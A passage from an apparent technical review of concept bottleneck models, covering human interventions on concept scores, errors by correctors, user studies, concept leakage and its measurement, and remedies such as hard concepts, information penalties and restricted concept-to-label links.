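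The unnamed variables greatly improved accuracy when concepts were missing. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, the original stochastic model was 49 percent accurate and the residual version 68 percent. With 9 of the 85 AwA2 attributes, the figures were 68 and 92 percent. Corrections still raised accuracy, to above 90 percent on the reduced bird set once a program had corrected all 22 attributes. A simple classifier given only the 22 true values reached 85 percent.

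The corrections worked because of extra training as well as propagation. Marcou and colleagues also trained the model to give the right answer after all its concepts had been corrected. Without this training, a version with 500 unnamed variables hardly responded to corrections, although it used the same formula to pass them on. The training made it respond about as well as a version with 20.

### Correctors who make mistakes

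All of these results assume that the corrections are right. Park tested the effect of errors by having the program give the wrong value 20 percent of the time. The table shows accuracy averaged over the whole curve, from no corrections to all of them. In the last column, each model accounts for the known error rate.

| Data and model | No corrections | Perfect corrector | 20% wrong, taken at face value | 20% wrong, with allowance |
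|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, hard bottleneck | 67.3% | 96.0% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Birds, stochastic | 69.9% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Birds, latent class | 72.4% | 99.3% | 82.3% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, hard bottleneck | 68.8% | 81.9% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, stochastic | 70.9% | 83.0% | 67.1% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10, latent class | 71.5% | 84.5% | 67.3% | 78.5% |

On birds, the advantage of propagation disappears when the models treat every answer as correct, presumably because propagation spreads the mistakes too. On CIFAR-10, all three models do worse on average than they would with no help. This is not very surprising, because the models get about 86 percent of CIFAR-10 concepts right, and the program replaces their scores with answers that are right only 80 percent of the time. An error rate of 20 percent is plausible for amateurs, judging by the crowdworkers' descriptions of the birds.

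The latent class model makes its allowance by changing how strongly an answer counts as evidence. If a class gives a black crown a probability of $p$ and the user errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that the user reports a black crown is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 0.74. In the earlier example of two equally likely classes, a report of a black crown would now raise the probability of the all-black class from 0.5 to 0.74 instead of 0.9. If later answers contradict the report, the model can recover. The other two models allow for errors more crudely, by using 0.8 in place of 1 and 0.2 in place of 0, and on birds this made the hard bottleneck worse.

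Park's simulated user is wrong without knowing it. Real people often know that they are unsure, and *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) uses annotations from people recruited online to account for this, instead of assuming that the person is always certain and correct. Someone who is 70 percent sure of a bone spur might then enter 0.7 instead of 1. The hard bottleneck's result on birds suggests that a model may handle such values badly if it was trained only on zeros and ones.

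A system could also ask for help only where the person is more likely to be right than the model. Suppose that findings with a score of 0.9 are present nine times in ten, and that a tired radiologist judges spurs correctly 80 percent of the time. Replacing the model's judgement with hers would make the spur finding less accurate on average. If she says the spur is absent, and her mistakes are independent of the model's, the chance that it is present should fall from 90 percent but still be 69 percent.

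This strengthens the case for checking the least confident scores first. A model is close to guessing when its score is near 0.5, so even a mediocre reader can improve on it. The expected-change rule had the radiologist check the spur, where she is less reliable than the model. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains the model to decide when to defer to an expert for an intervention, given that the expert may be inaccurate.

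### When people made the corrections

Very few studies have measured whether corrections by real people improve decisions. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two such studies and describes them as the first in which people and a concept bottleneck model worked on a task together.

In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that was right on seven of them. They could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's diagnosis update. Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 adjustments in total, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. About half the adjustments looked like corrections, where the person moved a slider once, to one end or close to it. The rest looked more like experiments to see what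 effect they would have.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Of the 52 who could change the model's concepts, 23 did. People who saw concepts agreed with the model more often, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate, and some trusted the model when they shouldn't have. Showing the concepts without letting people change them had a similar effect on accuracy. Twelve experts are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is far from the steep gains seen with simulated correctors.

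*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample, 705 people. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and another told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest. Each participant judged ten items. For those who had the model's help, the model got eight right and two wrong. It listed only six concepts, so the order of checking them hardly mattered.

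In the email study, people working alone were right 76 percent of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 81 percent, and seeing its concepts as well raised it to 83 percent. People who could also change the concepts scored 83 percent too, and the differences between the three assisted groups were not statistically significant. Seeing the concepts helped when the model was wrong. People who saw them but could not change them were right on 68 percent of those emails, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer.

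Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models, and especially the ability to change concepts, can make people more accurate than they are alone or with an opaque model. They found this benefit only when people thought the task was hard, could easily recognise the concepts and interacted with the model. The last condition is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to interact, and those who did may have been more careful. The models in both papers were standard bottlenecks, so the studies don't show whether people would do better or worse with propagation.

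## How extra information leaks into concept scores

Replacing a concept's score with its true value can make a model's answer worse, as it often did with the soft bird models of Galliamov and colleagues. One likely cause is concept leakage, in which the score contains information about the answer or other concepts beyond what the concept itself provides. The label predictor learns to rely on this extra information, and replacing the score removes it.

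### Three species and one concept

Suppose a model has to tell apart three equally common bird species, A, B and C, using only the concept "red crown". Species A has no red crown, while B and C both have one. Someone who knows only whether the crown is red can always recognise A but has to guess between B and C. The best possible accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

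or 67 percent. A trained bottleneck model can beat this, because its score can be any number between 0 and 1.

| Species | Red crown | Model's score | Answer | Score set to the true value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Absent | 0.1 | A | 0 | A |
| B | Present | 0.7 | B | 1 | C |
| C | Present | 0.95 | C | 1 | C |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model gets the concept right every time. The label predictor has learned that a score of about 0.7 means species B and about 0.95 means species C, so it also gets the species right every time. If a user sees the red crown on a bird of species B and sets the score to 1, the model predicts C, because 1 is closer to 0.95 than to 0.7. When the user enters the true value for every bird, species accuracy falls from 100 to 67 percent.

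Joint training favors this arrangement. When a concept is present, the usual concept loss is $-\ln(\text{score})$, which is 0.36 at a score of 0.7 and 0.05 at 0.95, so giving B the lower score adds about 0.10 to the concept loss averaged over the three species. If B and C had the same score, the label predictor could at best give each a probability of one half. The task loss would then be $\ln 2 = 0.69$ on those two species, or 0.46 averaged over all three. Leaking therefore reduces the total loss unless $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 4.5, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 in their bird experiments.

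A larger $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily stop the leak. Training could move the two scores to 0.99 and 0.999, which would make the concept loss tiny but still distinguish B from C. A label predictor that takes raw logits would receive 4.6 and 6.9, which are easy to tell apart.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute this leakage to the training objective, which rewards a concept's representation for predicting the concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. They point out that, in the worst case, the representation could encode the entire input and still meet the objective.

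*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The model uses concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that. If training encodes hints of spread in the tumour-grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade will also unknowingly change the model's evidence about spread.

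### Counting the extra information

Information theory makes it possible to put a number on the leak. The entropy of a variable, written $H$, measures how uncertain its value is. For three equally likely species it is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y; C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $H(Y \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer $Y$ once the concept $C$ is known. In the example, no uncertainty remains when the crown is not red. When it is red, which is two thirds of the time, the species could be B or C, so 1 bit remains. The average is 0.67 bits, so the concept carries $1.58 - 0.67 = 0.92$ bits about the species (from unrounded figures). The model's score leaves no uncertainty, so it carries all 1.58 bits, and the leak is the difference of 0.67 bits.

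Espinosa Zarlenga uses this comparison to define two kinds of leakage. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat{C}_i$ for the model's representation of it. Leakage about the task means that

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

and leakage between concepts means that, for some other concept $j$,

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

Suppose the model above also had the concept "white throat", which only species C has. Knowing whether the crown is red gives 0.25 bits of information about whether the throat is white. The crown's score gives 0.92 bits, which is enough to settle it. A user who edits the crown score would therefore also change the evidence about the throat. A user who corrects the throat score could change too little, because the crown score would still carry the old evidence.

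Parisini and colleagues note that leakage between concepts can help a model when nobody corrects its concept scores. If the model misjudges one concept, the other scores still hold some of the missing information.

### Concepts that have nothing to do with the answer

Early reports attributed leakage to joint training, which rewards the concept half of the model for passing on information about the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs with sequential training, where the concept half is trained without the task labels.

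In one experiment, a model classified images of handwritten digits as odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore absent from every image, so their true values carried no information. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, the label predictor should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

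This happens because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its score can be slightly higher even though both scores are close to zero. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" scores correlated with the main direction in which the images varied, with a coefficient of −0.72. That direction alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86 percent accuracy. The label predictor could therefore use this information even though the scores were not trained to carry it.

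They then tried concepts with no meaning. Each was defined by a random plane through the space of pixel values, and the concept was "present" if an image fell on one side of the plane. They compared how well the model's graded ("soft") scores and the concepts' yes-or-no ("hard") values predicted odd or even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from graded scores |
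|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A similar network that worked directly from the pixels reached 99 percent. A hundred meaningless concepts therefore preserved most of the useful information, and the gap between the two columns widened as the number of concepts grew. Predictions from the yes-or-no values were also much more accurate than guessing. This isn't leakage as defined above, because the true values carry the information, but it means good accuracy through a bottleneck is weak evidence that the concepts are relevant. Mahinpei and colleagues warn, for example, that even if a score for "increased tremors" is predictive, tremors may not be strongly linked to Parkinson's disease in the data.

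Another experiment removed a concept the model needed. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer unless they disagree, which happens half the time, so the best possible accuracy using them alone is 75 percent. The jointly trained model achieved more than 90 percent. Each of its two concept scores had become a moderately good predictor of the missing concept. Given one positive and one negative example of that concept, either score would rank them correctly about 75 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

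Leakage can make an inaccurate concept model look better than a perfect one. In a synthetic dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5 percent accuracy. A model that got the concepts right only 87 percent of the time predicted the answer with 95.9 percent accuracy. Restricting its scores to between 0 and 1 lowered this to 89.5 percent, still far above the 74.5 percent from the true concepts.

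Later tests had similar results. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them to 0 or 1 reduced it to about 50 percent. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) tested random concepts on CIFAR-10, using image representations from CLIP. Even the paper's own model, a hierarchy designed to resist leakage, reached 75 percent accuracy with these random concepts, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten classes.

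### Measuring leakage in a trained model

The easiest measure is surplus accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_{\text{model}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\, 0)$$

where $\text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the best accuracy anyone could get from the true concepts. They adapted it from *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), which defines leakage through the classification loss. In the three-species example, $\Lambda$ is 33 percentage points.

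Kalampalikis and colleagues found almost the same surplus in a real model. They used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of ten types of clothing, and a concept set that can't separate all ten. For instance, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops". The true concepts allow 60 percent accuracy, but a standard bottleneck model reached 91 percent. As a program corrected the model's concepts, its accuracy fell to 60 percent.

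That fall in accuracy was unavoidable. Once someone corrects every concept score, a model without a side channel can use only the true concept values, so it can't be more accurate than the best predictor based on those values. It will therefore lose at least the surplus, which is the accuracy it had above that limit before the corrections.

A surplus of zero is less informative. The standard bird labels identify every species, so the optimum is 100 percent, which no model can exceed. Yet Kalampalikis and colleagues' standard bird model lost accuracy under some corrections. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gets around this limit by comparing a simple classifier trained on the first few true concepts with another trained on the model's scores for the same concepts, then repeating this with more concepts. A few true concepts leave the answer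 uncertain even when the full list doesn't, so extra information in the scores may be detectable.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the leaked information itself:

$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

Leakage is the uncertainty about the answer that the model's scores remove for someone who already knows all the true concepts. For the three species, 0.67 bits of uncertainty remain given the true concepts and none remain once the scores are added, so the leakage is $0.67 - 0 = 0.67$ bits. In practice, researchers estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then subtracting the second classifier's average loss from the first's.

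A test of the method used artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates mostly rose and fell as expected, but their reliability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable, while random forests often produced negative estimates, even though an amount of information cannot be negative. Because the test used only artificial data, it is unclear how accurate the estimates would be for a real model.

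Parisini and colleagues calculate a separate score for each concept. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) score is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y),\ 0\}}{H(Y)}$$

Dividing by $H(Y)$ puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The red-crown concept would score $0.67 / 1.58 = 0.42$. An interconcept leakage (ICL) score compares how strongly the model's scores for two concepts are related with how strongly the true concepts are related. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage can be uneven within a model, so users could use the CTL and ICL scores to identify which concepts are risky to edit. But because these scores cover only one or two concepts at a time, they can miss leakage spread across many. If each of 112 concept scores contains only a little extra information, every CTL score will be small, even though the concept scores together might identify the species. Makonnen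 and colleagues' measure covers all the concept scores at once, which also makes it harder to estimate.

Park tested the latent class model for leakage in two other ways. In the first test, Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained the model. Shuffled labels no longer describe the images, so a model that still predicts the answer well must be getting its information some other way. In the second test, Park compared the model's accuracy using its own concept scores with its accuracy after correcting all of them. Neither test showed any sign of leakage, but the concept labels were complete in both, and leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete.

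### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to compare models that differed in one respect at a time, and found four main causes of leakage. The first is a low weight on the concept loss, as the three-species example suggests. Raising this weight, $\lambda$, reduced leakage but never eliminated it in soft models. With $\lambda$ above about 10, some models learned the task badly, and leakage rose again in some.

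Scores that can carry more information than the concept needs also leak more. Models that passed raw logits to the label predictor had a higher minimum level of leakage than models that passed probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ reduced their leakage less.

Missing concepts can also increase leakage. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of $\lambda$ on each. The incomplete set produced more leakage than the complete one in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Without the extra information, these models would have been much less accurate. On the bird dataset, keeping only 22 of the 112 attributes lowered the highest accuracy possible from true concepts from 100 to 84 percent.

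The last cause is a label predictor that is too simple. Suppose the answer depends on whether two findings occur together. A linear predictor can only add up their separate contributions, so it can't represent the combination. Training can make up for this by raising the score of the first finding whenever the second is present. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with a linear predictor in seven of nine comparisons where the true rule was not linear. This may explain why Koh and colleagues' knee model responded less well to corrections with a linear label predictor, a result that puzzled them. A simple label predictor is easier for a person to read, but it can make the concept scores less trustworthy.

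### How well leakage predicts failed corrections

Accuracy doesn't show how a model will respond to corrections. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both got every concept and every answer right. After a program set all the concepts to their true values, the first model still made no errors, but the second answered correctly only about a third of the time. Leakage scores distinguished the two models before the concepts were corrected.

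To test this more widely, they trained many models on each dataset and measured how far each model's accuracy after full correction fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. The table shows how strongly this gap correlated with the leakage scores. It also includes the Oracle Impurity Score, an earlier measure computed by training small networks to predict one concept from the representation of another.

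| Dataset | Leakage about the task (CTL) | Leakage between concepts (ICL) | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table of numbers | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Simple 2D shapes | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Simple 3D shapes | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so leakage about the task accounts for about 70 percent of the differences between models on the 3D shapes, half on the birds and a quarter on the skin lesions. The measure works worst on the medical data, where a designer would most want to rely on it. The models covered a wide range of $\lambda$, from 0.001 to 10 on the birds and skin lesions. Among models that a designer would consider using, the differences in leakage would be smaller and the correlations probably weaker.

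The tests measured the loss after someone has corrected every concept, but people usually correct a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define intervention harm for any set $S$ of corrected concepts:

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

$R_S$ is the expected task loss after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $R_\varnothing$ is the expected loss with no corrections. If $R_S > R_\varnothing$, the corrections do damage on average. Correcting two or three concepts can do damage even in a model where correcting every concept is safe, so a good result at the end of an intervention curve doesn't show that partial corrections are safe. Verghese and colleagues found more harm from corrections when the concept set was less complete, which is also when Parisini and colleagues found more leakage.

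A model can perform well after its concept scores are corrected and still leak extra information. Concept embedding models represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the concept's score determines how they are mixed before reaching the label predictor. A correction selects one of the vectors, but the network computes both from the image, so any extra information in the selected vector still reaches the label predictor. According to Parisini and colleagues, such models classified birds with nearly the same accuracy after up to 90 percent of their concepts were removed, which suggests that the vectors carry much more information than the concepts.

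Designers often train these models with simulated corrections, which can create another kind of leak. The network can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the concept's true state. A correction then improves the answer partly because it selects the more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on the bird dataset and the synthetic table, but not on their other three datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage of this general kind is worth having. But the improvement doesn't show that the label predictor uses the concept as a person would.

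A low leakage score does not guarantee control, because a model whose concept scores carry no extra information could still take its answer from a side channel.

All these measures also depend on accurate concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the ten datasets most used in papers on concept bottlenecks and found noisy concept labels in at least six. If a label is wrong, a score that correctly detects the concept can look as if it carries extra information. By the surplus measure, the bird model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on descriptions of individual photographs has a leak of about 20 percentage points. Some of that may come from labelling errors, such as a crowdworker wrongly describing a wing that the model detected correctly.

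## Removing leakage and what it costs

A leaky score carries extra information in fine gradations, such as the difference between 0.7 and 0.95 that distinguished two red-crowned species. Designers have tried rounding the scores, penalising these gradations during training and limiting which answers each score can influence. Removing a leak can make corrections more reliable, but it also removes any accuracy the leak provided.

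### Passing on only yes or no

A hard bottleneck model gives its label predictor only 0s and 1s. In the red-crown example, 0.7 and 0.95 both become 1, so the model can no longer distinguish species B from species C, and its accuracy falls to 67 percent, the most the concept alone allows. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that the soft scores contain but the hard values don't.

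Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), use a gentler version. Their hard models treat each score as a probability, draw many random lists of 0s and 1s, and average the label predictor's answers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid x)}\left[\,p(y \mid c)\,\right]$$

With a score of 0.7, the crown is red in 70 percent of the draws. The model keeps its uncertainty about the crown but can't use the score to encode extra information. Its label predictor learned from true concepts and gives B and C equal probability whenever the crown is red, so the two tie at every score. A score of 0.7 gives A 30 percent and B and C 35 percent each, while a score of 0.95 gives A 5 percent and B and C 47.5 percent each.

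Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why hard models tend to be less accurate before any corrections. If the concept list is incomplete, a hard model can't make up for the gaps by leaking. It also predicts each concept separately, even when concepts depend on each other. Suppose a blurred animal has either fur or scales, and both concepts score 0.5. Drawing each concept separately gives the animal both features a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, but the label predictor was never trained on such animals. A soft model's label predictor can learn to interpret a pair of 0.5s.

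Their solution is to predict the concepts one after another:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

Each prediction depends on the earlier ones, so a draw that includes fur will almost never include scales. This complicates corrections, because a user may correct "scales" after the model has drawn "fur". Havasi and colleagues therefore weight each draw by the probability it gave to the corrected value. If the user says the animal has scales, draws with fur get almost no weight, and the average shifts towards animals without fur.

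On the bird data, this model got all 112 attributes right for 81 percent of photographs, compared with 68 percent for an ordinary hard model and 48 percent for the soft joint model that was best at naming species. A soft joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ almost never got them all right but named 82 percent of species correctly. Corrections improved both hard models but quickly made the soft joint models worse.

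The hard models had advantages in this comparison that were unrelated to rounding. Their label predictor had two layers, while the soft models' was linear, and they trained for at least 150 passes through the data instead of 60. The soft model with independent training also got every attribute right only 48 percent of the time, less often than the ordinary hard model, although their concept halves had the same training objective. Rounding can't explain that gap, because it happens after the concept half makes its predictions. On hospital records, where both models trained for 20 passes, they predicted concepts equally well.

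Predicting concepts in sequence is also slow. With the 22 concepts in the hospital data, each training pass took about six times as long as for an ordinary hard model.

Newer results suggest that rounding lowers accuracy only slightly when the concepts are nearly sufficient for the task. Park found that hard models named 67.3 percent of bird species correctly and soft models 67.5 percent, and the gap on CIFAR-100 was just over one percentage point. Rounding lowers accuracy much more when important concepts are missing.

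Park also compared a hard model with a label-free one, which learns its concepts from CLIP and passes continuous values to the label predictor. Both started at about 87 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. After 50 random corrections, the hard model had reached 89 percent and the label-free model had fallen to 78 percent. But the hard model's accuracy also dropped once the program had corrected nearly all 143 concepts. A hard model doesn't pass gradations to the label predictor, so a drop after corrections isn't proof of this kind of leakage. Errors in the automatic concept labels could also cause a drop.

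### Penalising the extra information

Rounding discards information after the model has computed its scores. A training penalty can instead discourage the model from putting it there. Galliamov and colleagues train their models to maximise

$$I(Z; \hat{C}) + I(\hat{C}; Y) - \beta\, I(X; \hat{C})$$

where $Z$ stands for the network's features just before the concept layer. The first term rewards features that determine the concepts, and the second rewards concept scores that predict the answer. The third penalises everything the scores reveal about the image, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. In one of their two versions, the training loss is, apart from a constant,

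$$L_Y + L_C + \beta\, I(X; \hat{C})$$

which is ordinary joint training plus a penalty. To estimate the penalty, the model adds random noise to each concept's logit and compares how likely the result is for this image with how likely it is for images in general. A large difference means that the logit reveals a lot about the image.

This penalty also applies to information that a score should contain, such as the colour of the crown, which also comes from the image. The concept loss has to preserve that information.

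Almudévar and colleagues penalise only what a representation holds beyond its own concept, $I(\hat{C}_j; X \mid C_j)$. In the red-crown example, that is only the leaked 0.67 bits. Their minimal concept bottleneck models minimise

$$L_Y + \beta L_C + \gamma \sum_j D\big(p(\hat{c}_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(\hat{c}_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ weights the concept loss, $\gamma$ weights the penalty, and $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distribution $p$ describes the representation the model computes from the image, and $q$ describes one that depends only on the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, $q$ is centred at 3 for "present" and at $-3$ for "absent". Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so each term of the penalty is half the squared distance between the model's value and the target.

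Suppose the model gives red-crowned birds of species B a value of 2.5 and those of species C a value of 3.5. Each bird then incurs a penalty of $0.125\gamma$. The noise also makes the difference less useful, because a label predictor could tell the two species apart only 69 percent of the time during training. Without noise, even a tiny difference would be enough to tell them apart.

This design also makes corrections simpler. A user's "present" becomes 3 and "absent" becomes $-3$. The label predictor has been trained to handle these values, so nobody has to choose percentiles.

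Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty by leaving some attributes out of the concept list and measuring how much the representations still revealed about them. On their scale, 0 means the representations reveal nothing about an attribute beyond what the listed concepts reveal, and 100 means they remove all uncertainty about it.

| Penalty | Simple 3D shapes, leakage | Simple 3D shapes, task accuracy | CIFAR-10, leakage | CIFAR-10, task accuracy |
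|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 100.0% | 18.5 | 73.8% |
| Low | 2.5 | 100.0% | 18.0 | 72.4% |
| Medium | 0.2 | 32.2% | 18.1 | 70.8% |
| High | 0.0 | 30.1% | 17.6 | 70.5% |

On the simple shapes, a strong penalty removed the leakage and most of the accuracy, because the listed concepts contain little information about the answer. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by about three points and removed hardly any of the measured leakage. Concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 85 percent, so the models had not simply become worse at recognising concepts.

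The low-penalty result shows a weakness in the leakage score. The task was to name the object's shape, but the score measured leakage of the floor and wall colours. A model that still names every shape correctly must be passing on information about the shape, and a leakage score of 2.5 doesn't show that.

Galliamov and colleagues' results raise a different doubt, because their penalty often made models more accurate, which removing a leak should not normally do. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, a soft joint model's accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent. They also measured more information about the image in the penalised models' scores than in the plain bottleneck models' scores, although the penalty should have had the opposite effect. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain models discard useful as well as irrelevant information.

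Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 changed bird accuracy by less than one percentage point, with no clear trend. The penalised models also have a noisy concept layer that the plain ones lack. Galliamov and colleagues did not report results for the noisy layer with $\beta = 0$, so the noise may account for part of the improvement.

### Restricting which concepts reach which answers

Kalampalikis and colleagues leave the scores graded and restrict where they can go. The designer draws a graph of permitted links, and the model removes every other connection. With a linear label predictor and no side channel, the raw score for answer $j$ is

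$$\ell_j = b_j + \sum_i A_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, \hat{c}_i$$

where $w_{ij}$ is a learned weight, $b_j$ is a constant, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if concept $i$ may influence answer $j$ and 0 otherwise. In the clothing data, "tops" may influence "T-shirt", but "shoes" may not. A hint about T-shirts hidden in the "shoes" score therefore can't raise the score for "T-shirt". The graph also restricts which features each concept can draw on, and scores for mutually exclusive concepts have to add up to 1.

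The parts were tested separately on the incomplete clothing data, where the true concepts allow 60 percent accuracy. With links between concepts restricted but links to answers left open, the model reached 90 percent, a surplus of 30 points over that limit. Making exclusive scores add up to 1 reduced the surplus to about 8 points. Restricting the links from concepts to answers eliminated it, and accuracy fell to 57 percent.

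The restriction doesn't prevent all leakage. Species B and C both depend on the red crown, so both links must stay. With suitable weights, even a linear label predictor could predict B at a score of 0.7 and C at 0.95. This apparently did not happen with the clothes, but the graph alone does not rule it out. The method also requires a designer who knows which concepts should matter for which answers.

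### Comparing the remedies on birds

The bird results come from models with different networks and training schedules, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Remedy | Species accuracy without it | Species accuracy with it | Change in measured leakage | Effect on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts in sequence (Havasi and colleagues) | 82.7% | 81.7% | Not measured | Accuracy rises with corrections instead of falling |
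| Penalty on all image information (Galliamov and colleagues) | 70.8% | 72.6% | Oracle Impurity Score falls from 4.7 to 2.0 | Average over the curve rises from 54% to 65% |
| Medium penalty on information beyond the concept (Almudévar and colleagues) | 77.6% | 77.4% | Information about omitted attributes falls from 3.8 to 2.8 | Among the best results of the models compared |
| Restricted links (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | 73.8% | 71.1% | No surplus accuracy in either model | Accuracy rises consistently, but in a version with a side channel |

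None of the remedies lowers performance by more than about three points, but leakage improves a model's predictions less when the full set of attributes identifies every species. Almudévar and colleagues used only 12 of the 27 attribute groups, and their reduction in leakage is about as large as the variation between runs.

The result in the second row depends on the leakage measure. The Niche Impurity Score, a companion to the Oracle Impurity Score, measures information spread across several concepts rather than within single ones, and it fell only from 66 to 62. The penalty may have been much better at removing leakage from individual concept scores than leakage spread across several of them.

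Almudévar and colleagues found about as much leakage in two designs with hard concepts as in plain bottleneck models, because they measured the representations before rounding. Corrections still worked better in the hard designs, since the label predictor never received the extra information. Anyone who reads the graded scores from before rounding would still see numbers affected by leakage.

### Entering wrong values on purpose

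Most tests of concept corrections use only true concept values. *Towards More Holistic Interpretability* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) also tests wrong values, which should make a model's answers worse if it really uses its concepts.

A plain bottleneck model passed this test on both birds and animals. Its accuracy approached 100 percent when every value was right and fell to almost zero when every value was wrong. A concept embedding model, whose label predictor receives a vector for each concept, responded much less. On the animal photographs in AwA2, its accuracy started at 76 percent, rose to 80 percent with all the right values and fell only to 56 percent with all the wrong ones, compared with 2 percent for guessing among the 50 kinds of animal. The vectors must therefore carry a lot of information about the animal whichever value a person enters.

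But the wrong-value test can't detect a leak that disappears when someone overwrites the score. Suppose a program enters the wrong value for every bird in the red-crown example. Species A gets a score of 1, so the model calls it C, while B and C get a score of 0, so the model calls them A. Accuracy falls to zero, just as it would in a model with no leak. The leak shows up only when the program enters the true values.

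A fall in accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses a concept as a person would. Reversing all 112 bird attributes gives a bird every listed wing colour except its own. The training data contained no such bird, so the label predictor's output is weak evidence of how it would respond to one wrong colour on an otherwise correct list.

A strong response to wrong values isn't always desirable either. It shows that the person has control, but it also means their mistakes do more damage.

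## Side channels and the dispute over harmless leakage

Removing leakage lowers accuracy most when the concept list lacks something the task needs. A designer with such a list can accept the lower accuracy, add the missing concepts or give the model a side channel. Adding concepts is often impractical. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models built from automatically found and labelled concepts still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones, which suggests that these concept lists are incomplete too. The automatic methods also need concepts that people can put into words and a large pretrained model that covers the subject, so they don't suit very specialised tasks.

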